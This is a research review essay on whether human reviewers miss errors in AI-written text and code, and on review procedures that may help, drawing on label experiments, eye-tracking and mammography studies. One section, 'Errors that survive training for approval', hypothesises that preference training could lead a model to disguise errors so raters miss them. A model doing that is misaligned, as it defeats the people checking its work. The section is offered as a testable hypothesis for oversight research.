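False labels work only if reviewers believe them, and many probably would. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.5. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey of peer reviewers in human-computer interaction, whose guesses about who had written abstracts were not significantly better than chance.

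Some readers are much better than others at telling AI writing from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), participants judged 30 articles by people and 30 by language models, matched by title. Five experts who often used ChatGPT for writing were highly accurate, while non-experts did about as well as guessing.

Readers like those five would recognise AI style and not believe that a colleague had written the draft, so they would in effect belong in the bottom right cell of the table whatever the researchers told them. The experiment would then underestimate the harm that AI style does to readers who don't recognise it. It would help to ask reviewers at the end who they thought the author was and analyse those who believed the label separately. But this would lose part of the benefit of random assignment, because people who disbelieve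 a false label may also be more careful readers in general.

### The same code under different labels

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. They varied whether the revision was correct, how complex the code was, and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions. Greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

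A developer who accepts an incorrect revision has missed an error, so this experiment comes close to answering whether an AI label makes reviewers miss more. It did not compare AI-styled work with rough human work, so it doesn't show whether style matters. A small effect of the label could also have gone undetected. And the developers only had to accept or reject one marked revision, whereas someone reviewing a long report first has to find the error. A label that changes where people look would have more effect when they are reviewing a long report.

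In an older experiment, reported by Huang, Leach and colleagues in 2020, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept code changes when the label named a machine as the author. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool of the time, not a language model. The lower acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the students caught more faulty changes, rejected more sound ones, or both.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how labelling code as AI-generated affects reviewers' attention. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, certain segments were labelled as generated by CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool. All the code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The labels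 rotated, so some participants saw a segment with a label and others saw the same segment without one.

People looked at labelled code for longer. On a complicated segment of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On a 6-line segment it added about 5 seconds, or a third, and on the quickest segments it made almost no difference. The label did not change how far people's eyes jumped from one point to the next. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

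That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Someone who reads a segment twice makes eye jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once at the same pace, but has checked it more. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more of its bugs. But the extra time may have had little to do with suspicion. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 practitioners said they used the prompt in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Unlabelled code had no prompt to compare, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "AI" from the effect of having more to read.

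The interviews suggest that a label could also change what reviewers look for. Twenty practitioners said they judged all the code by the same standards, but 12 said they looked for different things in the labelled segments. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic but poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The same label might therefore make one reviewer more likely to miss a logical error and another less likely, and an average over both could show no effect.

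Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but they did not count how many people found them, and they told the practitioners that nobody would assess their performance. The practitioners did write comments on each file. If those comments mention specific faults, the researchers could still compare how often people reported the same fault with and without the label. With about 16 people in each condition, only a large difference would stand out.

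Tang and colleagues had 28 participants check and repair code written by a language model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably recognise the code's source on their own. When the researchers disclosed it, participants searched more and looked back and forth between the code and its comments more often. Rahman and colleagues add that disclosure improved some aspects of how well participants checked and repaired the code.

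This is some evidence that a true label reduces misses in AI code. It fits the bottom row of the invented table, where reviewers do better when they know an AI wrote the draft. But the participants had to validate and repair the code, which makes people look for faults anyway, and the experiment had no human-written code for comparison.

### How much authors edit AI abstracts

The study that comes closest to testing both source and label in written text measured editing rather than errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students. Each person prepared three research abstracts for an imaginary conference. One of the three edited abstracts was then picked at random, and the person earned a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted it. Some people got the original abstracts of published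 papers, and others got abstracts that GPT-4o, a language model, had written from the same papers. Half of each group were told whether a person or an AI had written the abstracts.

The researchers counted the characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original abstract into the edited one.

| Abstract | Average edit, source hidden | Average edit, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
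| Human-written | 310 characters | 248 characters |
| AI-generated | 245 characters | 211 characters |
| Difference | 65 | 37 |

When the source was hidden, people changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68. When they knew the source, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

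Hazra and colleagues say that disclosure led people to edit AI and human abstracts by more similar amounts, but their data are too variable to establish this. The gap shrank by about 28 characters, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from a narrowing of 106 characters to a widening of 51. The uncertainty is actually larger, because each person edited three abstracts and the calculation treats those edits as independent.

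When people knew the source of the abstracts, they edited both the AI and human ones less, and the drop was larger for the human ones. Hazra and colleagues think people may hesitate to rewrite something they know a person wrote. If so, the gap narrowed because of politeness towards human authors, not suspicion of AI.

With the source hidden, people with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones, while people with lower degrees did the reverse. One caption in the paper gives the opposite result for those with doctorates, but the statistical results and the introduction both support the result given here. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers notice oddities in AI text that others take for quality. This would match Atlassian's finding that polish hardly affected managers, although the people with doctorates may simply have disliked the style.

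These results don't show how many errors anyone missed. The researchers had checked the material given to GPT-4o for factual accuracy, and they planted no mistakes in the abstracts. Leaving a sound sentence alone is not a missed error, and a 300-character edit may only replace good phrases with other good phrases. The human abstracts had already appeared at leading conferences, so they were not rough drafts.

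The reviewers' verdicts confirm that the amount of editing is a poor guide to quality. Reviewers judged whether each edited abstract did justice to the published original, without knowing the abstract's source. Editors of AI abstracts changed fewer characters on average when they knew the source, but reviewers accepted 77.3% of the results, compared with 70.6% when editors did not know, a difference that chance could explain. When editors did not know the source, reviewers accepted about the same share of human and AI abstracts, at 73.0% and 70.6%.

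Hazra and colleagues' set-up would suit an experiment with planted errors. Everyone had the paper's main findings on screen beside the abstract, so they could have detected a false number in the abstract. Researchers could put the same false number in both versions of the abstract and count how many people corrected it.

### What happens when AI code reaches reviewers at work

Records from software projects cover far more reviews than any experiment, but researchers can't calculate a miss rate from them because they don't know how many errors the code contained before review. The number of bugs found later depends on both how many errors were present and what share reviewers missed. If reviewers miss 25% of 20 errors in one set of changes and 50% of 10 errors in another, five errors remain in each. AI and human code could therefore have equal numbers of later bugs even if reviewers missed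 twice as large a share of the errors in one of them.

Projects sometimes accept AI-written code that nobody has reviewed, and bugs that enter this way are not evidence of how well people check AI code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written changes.

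The direction of the trend is in dispute. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which, over time, individual reviewers approved more AI changes and commented on fewer. In Agarwal's own data, AI changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who ran the AI counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

Reviewers seem to discuss AI-generated code slightly more than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more errors, that the code contained more of them, or that it needed more explanation. A reviewer can also spend several rounds on naming and formatting and still miss a serious bug.

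The tone of review comments, however, suggests that reviewers may be less critical of AI changes. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used software to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 proposed changes. Comments on AI changes were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted. Yet in one project, AI changes more often repeated logic that already existed elsewhere in the program. The researchers scored each change by the closest match between a new function and an existing one, and the average was 0.29 for AI changes and 0.15 for human ones. Such redundancy is a fault because a programmer who later fixes one copy may overlook the other.

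Huang and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that plausible-looking AI code creates a blind spot for reviewers. They measured emotions across all the projects but redundancy in only one, and did not check whether reviewers had pointed out the repeated code. A friendly comment can still ask the author to delete a duplicate function, and reviewers may see little point in being angry with software. Comments on AI changes were also more often sad, which is hard to interpret as lowered vigilance. Reviewers who have never seen the existing function can't recognise the new one as a copy, so some of these misses would come from not knowing the codebase.

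Practitioners make the same claim about plausible code. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to sort 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions about code review, then built a theory from the arguments in them. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another complained of senior developers approving code that looks right but contains subtle bugs. Other writers described reading every line of AI code with suspicion. In the theory, clean-looking code leads to shallower review and scepticism leads to deeper review. These correspond to the effects of style and label in the invented table. The theory does not predict which effect is stronger, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a proposal for others to test.

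They also point out that a reviewer judges a change partly by what its author meant to achieve, but with AI code there may be no person who can explain why it does something in a particular way. Without that explanation, even an attentive reviewer may be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. This problem, which has little to do with polish, would lower discriminability, and reminding reviewers to be suspicious would not restore it.

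### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers say they are harder on AI code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. While 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI code than human code, 11.3% said they required less. If part of a change was probably right but they had no time to verify it, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change.

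Reviewers would also rely on different evidence to approve human and AI code. The most common reason to approve human code was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%), while for AI code it was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through the critical cases (55.2%).

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports similar caution about changes that had passed automated checks. Respondents said how willing they would be to accept such changes without further explanation. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 people were less willing when an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The paper acknowledges that these differences probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

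If reviewers act on what they say, they object to AI code more readily and should miss fewer errors in it. But the experiments give reason to doubt that they do. Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of the AI label on what developers accepted. Many practitioners in Khojah's study said they had reviewed the code labelled as AI-generated more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements did not change. People overestimate how well they proofread, so reviewers may also overestimate their vigilance with AI code.

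The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. The survey respondents were thinking of the AI code they see at work, which can be longer than human code and come without an author who can explain it. In a label experiment, everything except the label stays the same. Reviewers could be right to demand more evidence for AI code at work even if the word "AI" has no effect on them in a laboratory.

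Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI changes were harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project, more than the 46 who mentioned code that looks right but isn't. These answers can't show how often plausible code deceives the reviewers, because people don't know about the errors they have missed.

### Errors that survive training for approval

AI systems may also make errors that are harder to see than human errors, which could raise the miss rate even if neither style nor label had any effect. An experiment with identical errors in every draft would not test this.

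Huang and colleagues suggest a possible reason for this. Developers train many language models partly by having people compare answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters can mark an answer down only for errors they notice, so this training might remove obvious errors and leave subtle ones.

In a hypothetical example, a set of answers contains 60 obvious errors, of which reviewers miss 20%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they miss 80%. They miss 12 obvious and 32 subtle errors, or 44%. If training removes 50 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers miss 34 of the remaining 50, or 68%. Fewer errors get through, 34 instead of 44, but the miss rate rises even though the reviewers' skill and threshold for flagging an error have not changed. Unlike the prevalence effect, this rise does not depend on what reviewers expect.

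Reviewers miss more errors if training disguises errors instead of removing them. Suppose 20 of the 60 obvious errors become subtle. Reviewers then miss 8 of the 40 remaining obvious errors and 48 of the 60 subtle ones, a total of 56 instead of 44. A model could learn to disguise errors without any intention to deceive, as long as answers with subtle errors get better ratings than answers with obvious ones.

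Huang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the friendly comments on AI code, and they can't test it with their data. To test it directly, researchers could take questions with known answers, have people judge the same model's responses from before and after such training, and compare how many wrong responses people accept. They would also have to count how many right responses people reject, since training might make both right and wrong responses more convincing.

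## Review procedures that counter expectation

Reviewers can't drop their expectations just by resolving to be careful. Most of the radiologists in Guangzhou who said they had checked their blind spots still missed the breast mass. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect by making people search more thoroughly. Experimenters showed searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, made them wait before answering, and presented each display in two halves. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

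Other procedures change what reviewers know, see or have to do when they make a judgement.

### Judging before seeing the aid's answer

An aid that shows its answer immediately gives reviewers an expectation before they form their own view. Hiding the answer until they have recorded a judgment should prevent this. The official instructions for computer-aided detection (CAD) required radiologists to read the images before seeing its output, but that requirement isn't evidence that the order helps.

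Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared two ways of showing computer prompts to 20 students who had learned to recognise certain cancers. In each condition, the students searched 1,000 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. Of the mammograms with a cancer, 60% had a red box marking it correctly, 20% had a box only in the wrong place and 20% had no box. In one condition, the box appeared with the mammogram. In the other, students first decided whether there was a cancer, then saw the mammogram again with any box and gave a final answer.

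Students who judged each mammogram before seeing the boxes missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately. False alarms did not clearly differ. The improvement came mainly from mammograms on which the box marked the wrong place. When the box was correct, judging first made students miss more cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because some stuck to their first answer.

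The procedure may therefore do harm if the aid is accurate enough. By a rough estimate from Kunar's figures, the gain would disappear if the aid failed on fewer than about 15% to 26% of cancers, depending on how the overall averages were calculated.

The students also saw each mammogram twice, so part of the benefit may have come from the second look. Because they only pressed a key for "present" or "absent", a student who mistook a harmless spot for the cancer still counted as having found it. They took an average of 1.3 seconds for the first answer and 0.5 for the second, and a radiologist who has spent a minute on a mammogram may be more reluctant to change a first opinion.

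Judging first can also create a new expectation. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues that Kunar discusses, people examined less of an image on the first pass when they knew CAD marks would follow. They may have expected the marks to catch anything they missed.

### Marks shown only on request

CAD can also hide each mark until the reader asks about that spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tested such a system with four screening radiologists and five other people who could read mammograms. When they clicked on a spot that looked suspicious, the software showed its mark there, if it had one, and a score for how likely the spot was to be cancer.

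The nine readers judged 120 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Forty showed a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening. The average detection rate, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, was 25.1% without CAD and 34.8% with it. Because the comparison holds the false-alarm rate steady, the gain suggests that CAD made readers better at distinguishing cancers, not just more willing to report them. Readers took about 85 seconds per case either way.

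The radiologists gained much less than the others. Their detection rate rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, but one of the four did worse with CAD, so chance could explain the rise. Averaging their unaided scores with the software's by computer would have raised the rate to 32.7%, so they may have given the software's scores too little weight.

A Dutch team led by Rianne Hupse compared computer-aided detection (CAD) marks that readers requested with marks that appeared automatically. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, nine radiologists and three residents found 91% of 80 cancers with the requested marks and 84% with the automatic ones. Only the requested marks came with suspicion scores, which may account for some of the difference.

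Marks shown on request can correct a wrong decision about a spot the reader has noticed, but they can't direct the reader to a cancer they have overlooked. They also help only if people ask for them. In another experiment, Kunar let students choose whether to see the boxes after their first answer. The students chose to see them for only 34% of the mammograms, and not reliably more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but raised false alarms on 17% of healthy mammograms instead of 30%. People don't necessarily know when they need help, so a required check after a first judgement seems safer than an optional one when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

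### Inserting known errors

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make them more common by planting some. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports one, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

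Becker and colleagues tested whether inserted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts, and false alarms stayed rare, when the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and told students after each one whether they had found it.

But the benefit did not extend to a different target. In the second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the inserted targets were the same letter, students found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other.

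A third experiment used eye tracking to find out why. Inserted targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students didn't examine more of the display. Instead, they looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers inserted most often. If reviewers behave the same way, planting misspellings in reports will not help them find wrong dates.

Inserting targets can also make people say they see a target more often without making them better at telling targets from harmless things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compares inserting targets with the Australian practice, in which two people read each mammogram and a third decides when they disagree. Students searched artificial images, 4% of which contained a target. In the new procedure, only one student searched each image, which left time to add images that always contained a target, raising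 the overall share with a target to 44%. The students knew the purpose of the added images, as radiologists would.

When the targets were faint blobs meant to resemble tumours, the new procedure produced more hits but almost three times as many false alarms, which occurred on about 20% of the images without a target. Discriminability was about the same as with two readers. An easier search for letters gave weak evidence of an improvement. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

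Chen and Howe cite two studies with more encouraging results, one of people who screen cells for cervical cancer and one of baggage screeners. In both, short bursts of frequent targets made people better at telling targets from non-targets, as well as more willing to report a target. But the effect wears off within a few dozen trials, so the bursts would have to be repeated throughout the working day.

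Inserting targets takes a lot of work. Raising the share of items with a target from 4% to 44% means adding about 70 items with targets for every 100 real ones. The inserted items also have to be convincing. In interviews described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners said some projected threats were unrealistic because no terrorist would put a weapon where it was so easy to find. In written work, someone must also remove every planted error before publication.

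An easier alternative is to tell reviewers they have missed errors when they haven't. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that some of their correct "no" answers were misses. The false feedback made people more willing to report targets, and they found more of the rare ones. An organisation that did this to its staff would lose their trust when they found out.

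### Checklists and separate passes

A checklist can make reviewers expect an error they would otherwise not think of, but only if it names the error. Nearly all the radiologists whose list included a breast mass reported the mass, while most of those searching only for lung nodules did not. In Guangzhou, the general question about blind spots made almost no difference.

The same reasoning supports a separate pass for each kind of error. Schotter and colleagues found that people looking for non-words read differently from people looking for real words in the wrong place. Someone who has checked a report for spelling may not have compared any of its numbers with their source, and a second pass can be devoted to that comparison. The experiments did not compare several narrow passes with one general pass of the same total length, so they don't show whether separate passes are the best use of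 a reviewer's time.

Omissions need a separate check because nothing on the page draws attention to them. The reviewer can list what the document should contain before opening it, and then look for each item while reading. A doctor reviewing a draft reply to a sick child's parents might use the original message to list the diagnoses that would need urgent treatment, before seeing the draft's harmless explanation. For the proposal in Atlassian's experiment, the list would include a plan for getting employees to use the new website.

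Each additional pass takes time, and a list can narrow what a reviewer expects to find. A reviewer who has ticked every item may feel finished and overlook something that nobody thought to list, just as radiologists searching for nodules overlooked a gorilla in the scans. So it makes sense to read the whole document once before turning to the list.

### A second reader

A second reader can catch what the first one missed, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose a report contains 100 errors, 50 in the arithmetic and 50 in the description of the method. A reader who expects arithmetic errors misses 10% of those and 90% of the others, or 50 in total. If a second reader has the same expectation and their misses are otherwise independent, the pair still misses 41:

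50 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 41

If the second reader expects errors in the method instead, one of the two is alert to each kind, and together they miss only 9:

50 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9

In both cases each reader alone misses 50 errors. The second pair does better only because the two readers were looking for different things.

Experiments on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets give mixed results. Chen and Howe report that in an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar, however, cites her own earlier research, in which two people missed fewer cancers than one. Reading the mammogram together improved discriminability, the ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without, while the benefit of reading separately came from a smaller rise in the criterion, the amount of evidence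 needed to report a cancer.

The kind of target may explain part of the disagreement. *Errors in visual search* concludes that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, while people miss more of the hard-to-see ones consistently. Another look has a good chance of catching a random miss, but catching a consistent one requires looking differently, for example after someone has drawn attention to the faint targets.

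An organisation can make two readers approach the same work differently by giving each a separate question and not showing the second reader the first one's conclusion. A developer might check a code change for security while a colleague checks whether it does what the customer wanted. This roughly doubles the labour, and following up everything either reader reports adds false alarms. If each reader independently objects to 10% of sound items, at least one of them objects to 19%.

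### Reading the text in another form

Writers often hear that they should proofread aloud, backwards, on paper or in another font. The unfamiliar form is supposed to make them less likely to read what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. Some of these methods have better evidence and reasoning behind them than others.

Reading aloud does not expose every error. The people who left out one "the" when reading "the the" aloud said the sentence they expected, so listening to themselves would not have revealed the mistake. Text-to-speech software should avoid this problem because it reads the words as written. But it can't make a false date sound wrong, and words such as "mail" and "male" sound the same.

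Reading backwards, one word at a time, removes the context that makes the next word predictable. In theory, this should help with misspellings that produce non-words, but not with errors that only the context reveals, such as a missing word, a real word in the wrong place or a conclusion that contradicts the results. It is also slow, so it seems suited to a headline or a list of names but not to a long report.

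There is little evidence that changing the font helps reviewers catch errors. Only one very small experiment found that it reduced the Moses illusion, and an unfamiliar typescript may even make it harder for some writers to check their own text.

Printing a text does not change its words or their context, so it is not obvious why it would weaken the reader's expectations. It may still help in other ways, such as by keeping the reader away from email. A writer's impression that printing works is poor evidence, because people overestimate how well they have proofread.

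### Making correction cheap

Reviewers who have to correct every error they report have a reason to report fewer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. When a figure was wrong, half of the participants only had to reject it, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

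People who had to correct any AI figure they rejected accepted more of the wrong figures than people who could reject a figure without replacing it, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The additional work therefore seems to have raised people's criterion for reporting an error without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Removing that work should reduce misses but increase false alarms. This is worthwhile when a colleague can resolve a false alarm in a minute and a miss ends up in a published report, but it may not be when every objection starts a long investigation.

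Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group rejects. A small office could let a reviewer mark a passage as doubtful without rewriting it or explaining exactly what is wrong. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label may have worked partly because it similarly made raising doubts less socially awkward.

In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect on how people checked AI output. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so a few early errors don't reliably put people on guard. But nobody told the participants which of the first figures were wrong, and they may not have noticed. People with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong figures, but the researchers only measured this attitude, so it may not be the cause.

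Neither vigilance nor an easier way to make corrections helps reviewers who can't recognise an error. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a changed digit and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which emissions to count. The participants were not specialists, and many probably didn't understand the rules well enough to apply them.

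### Highlighted passages and AI critics

Software could highlight the doubtful passages in an AI draft, or a second model could criticise the draft. Either would show reviewers where to expect errors, much as computer-aided detection (CAD) does on a mammogram. Either would also carry the same risk as false-negative prompting, because reviewers might neglect passages that were not flagged, as readers did with unflagged images from a swallowed camera.

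In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled medical terms in text, and some of the experts saw labels suggested by software. The suggestions covered 76% of the terms they were supposed to mark. By one measure, experts with suggestions picked out a median of 31% of the compound terms, compared with 64% for those without. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right side of the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

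The experts caught many of the software's mistakes. When a suggested label was wrong, they took about 5 seconds longer than people labelling from scratch, which suggests that they stopped to correct it. They were better at correcting the software's suggestions than at adding labels it had left out. Reviewers of a highlighted draft may likewise be better at correcting errors in the highlighted passages than at finding errors elsewhere, although highlights are warnings and suggested labels are not.

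*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well experts judge an AI critic. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

The experts tended to agree less with the altered scores. Their agreement ratings could be used to identify the altered score in a pair of one altered and one sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing (a d′ of about 1 in the standard signal detection model). The experts did not accept the critic's scores blindly, but they were far from reliable at spotting the bad ones. The altered scores were easier to detect than many real errors, because the researchers kept only those that a viewer could check against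 the video and had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong.

When the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, its help reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. That may overstate the benefit, because the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. All the experts rated the videos on their own first, and no group saw the AI's scores immediately, so the experiment can't show whether judging first helped them resist the altered scores.

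Critics and highlights, like a second human reader, also need to be independent. A model that writes a false claim may fail to flag it when checking, which leaves the passage that most needs attention without a highlight. Reviewers can limit the damage by reading the draft and noting their own doubts before they turn the highlights on. If Kunar's results carry over to text, reading first will help most when the highlights are often misplaced, and could do harm when they are nearly always right.
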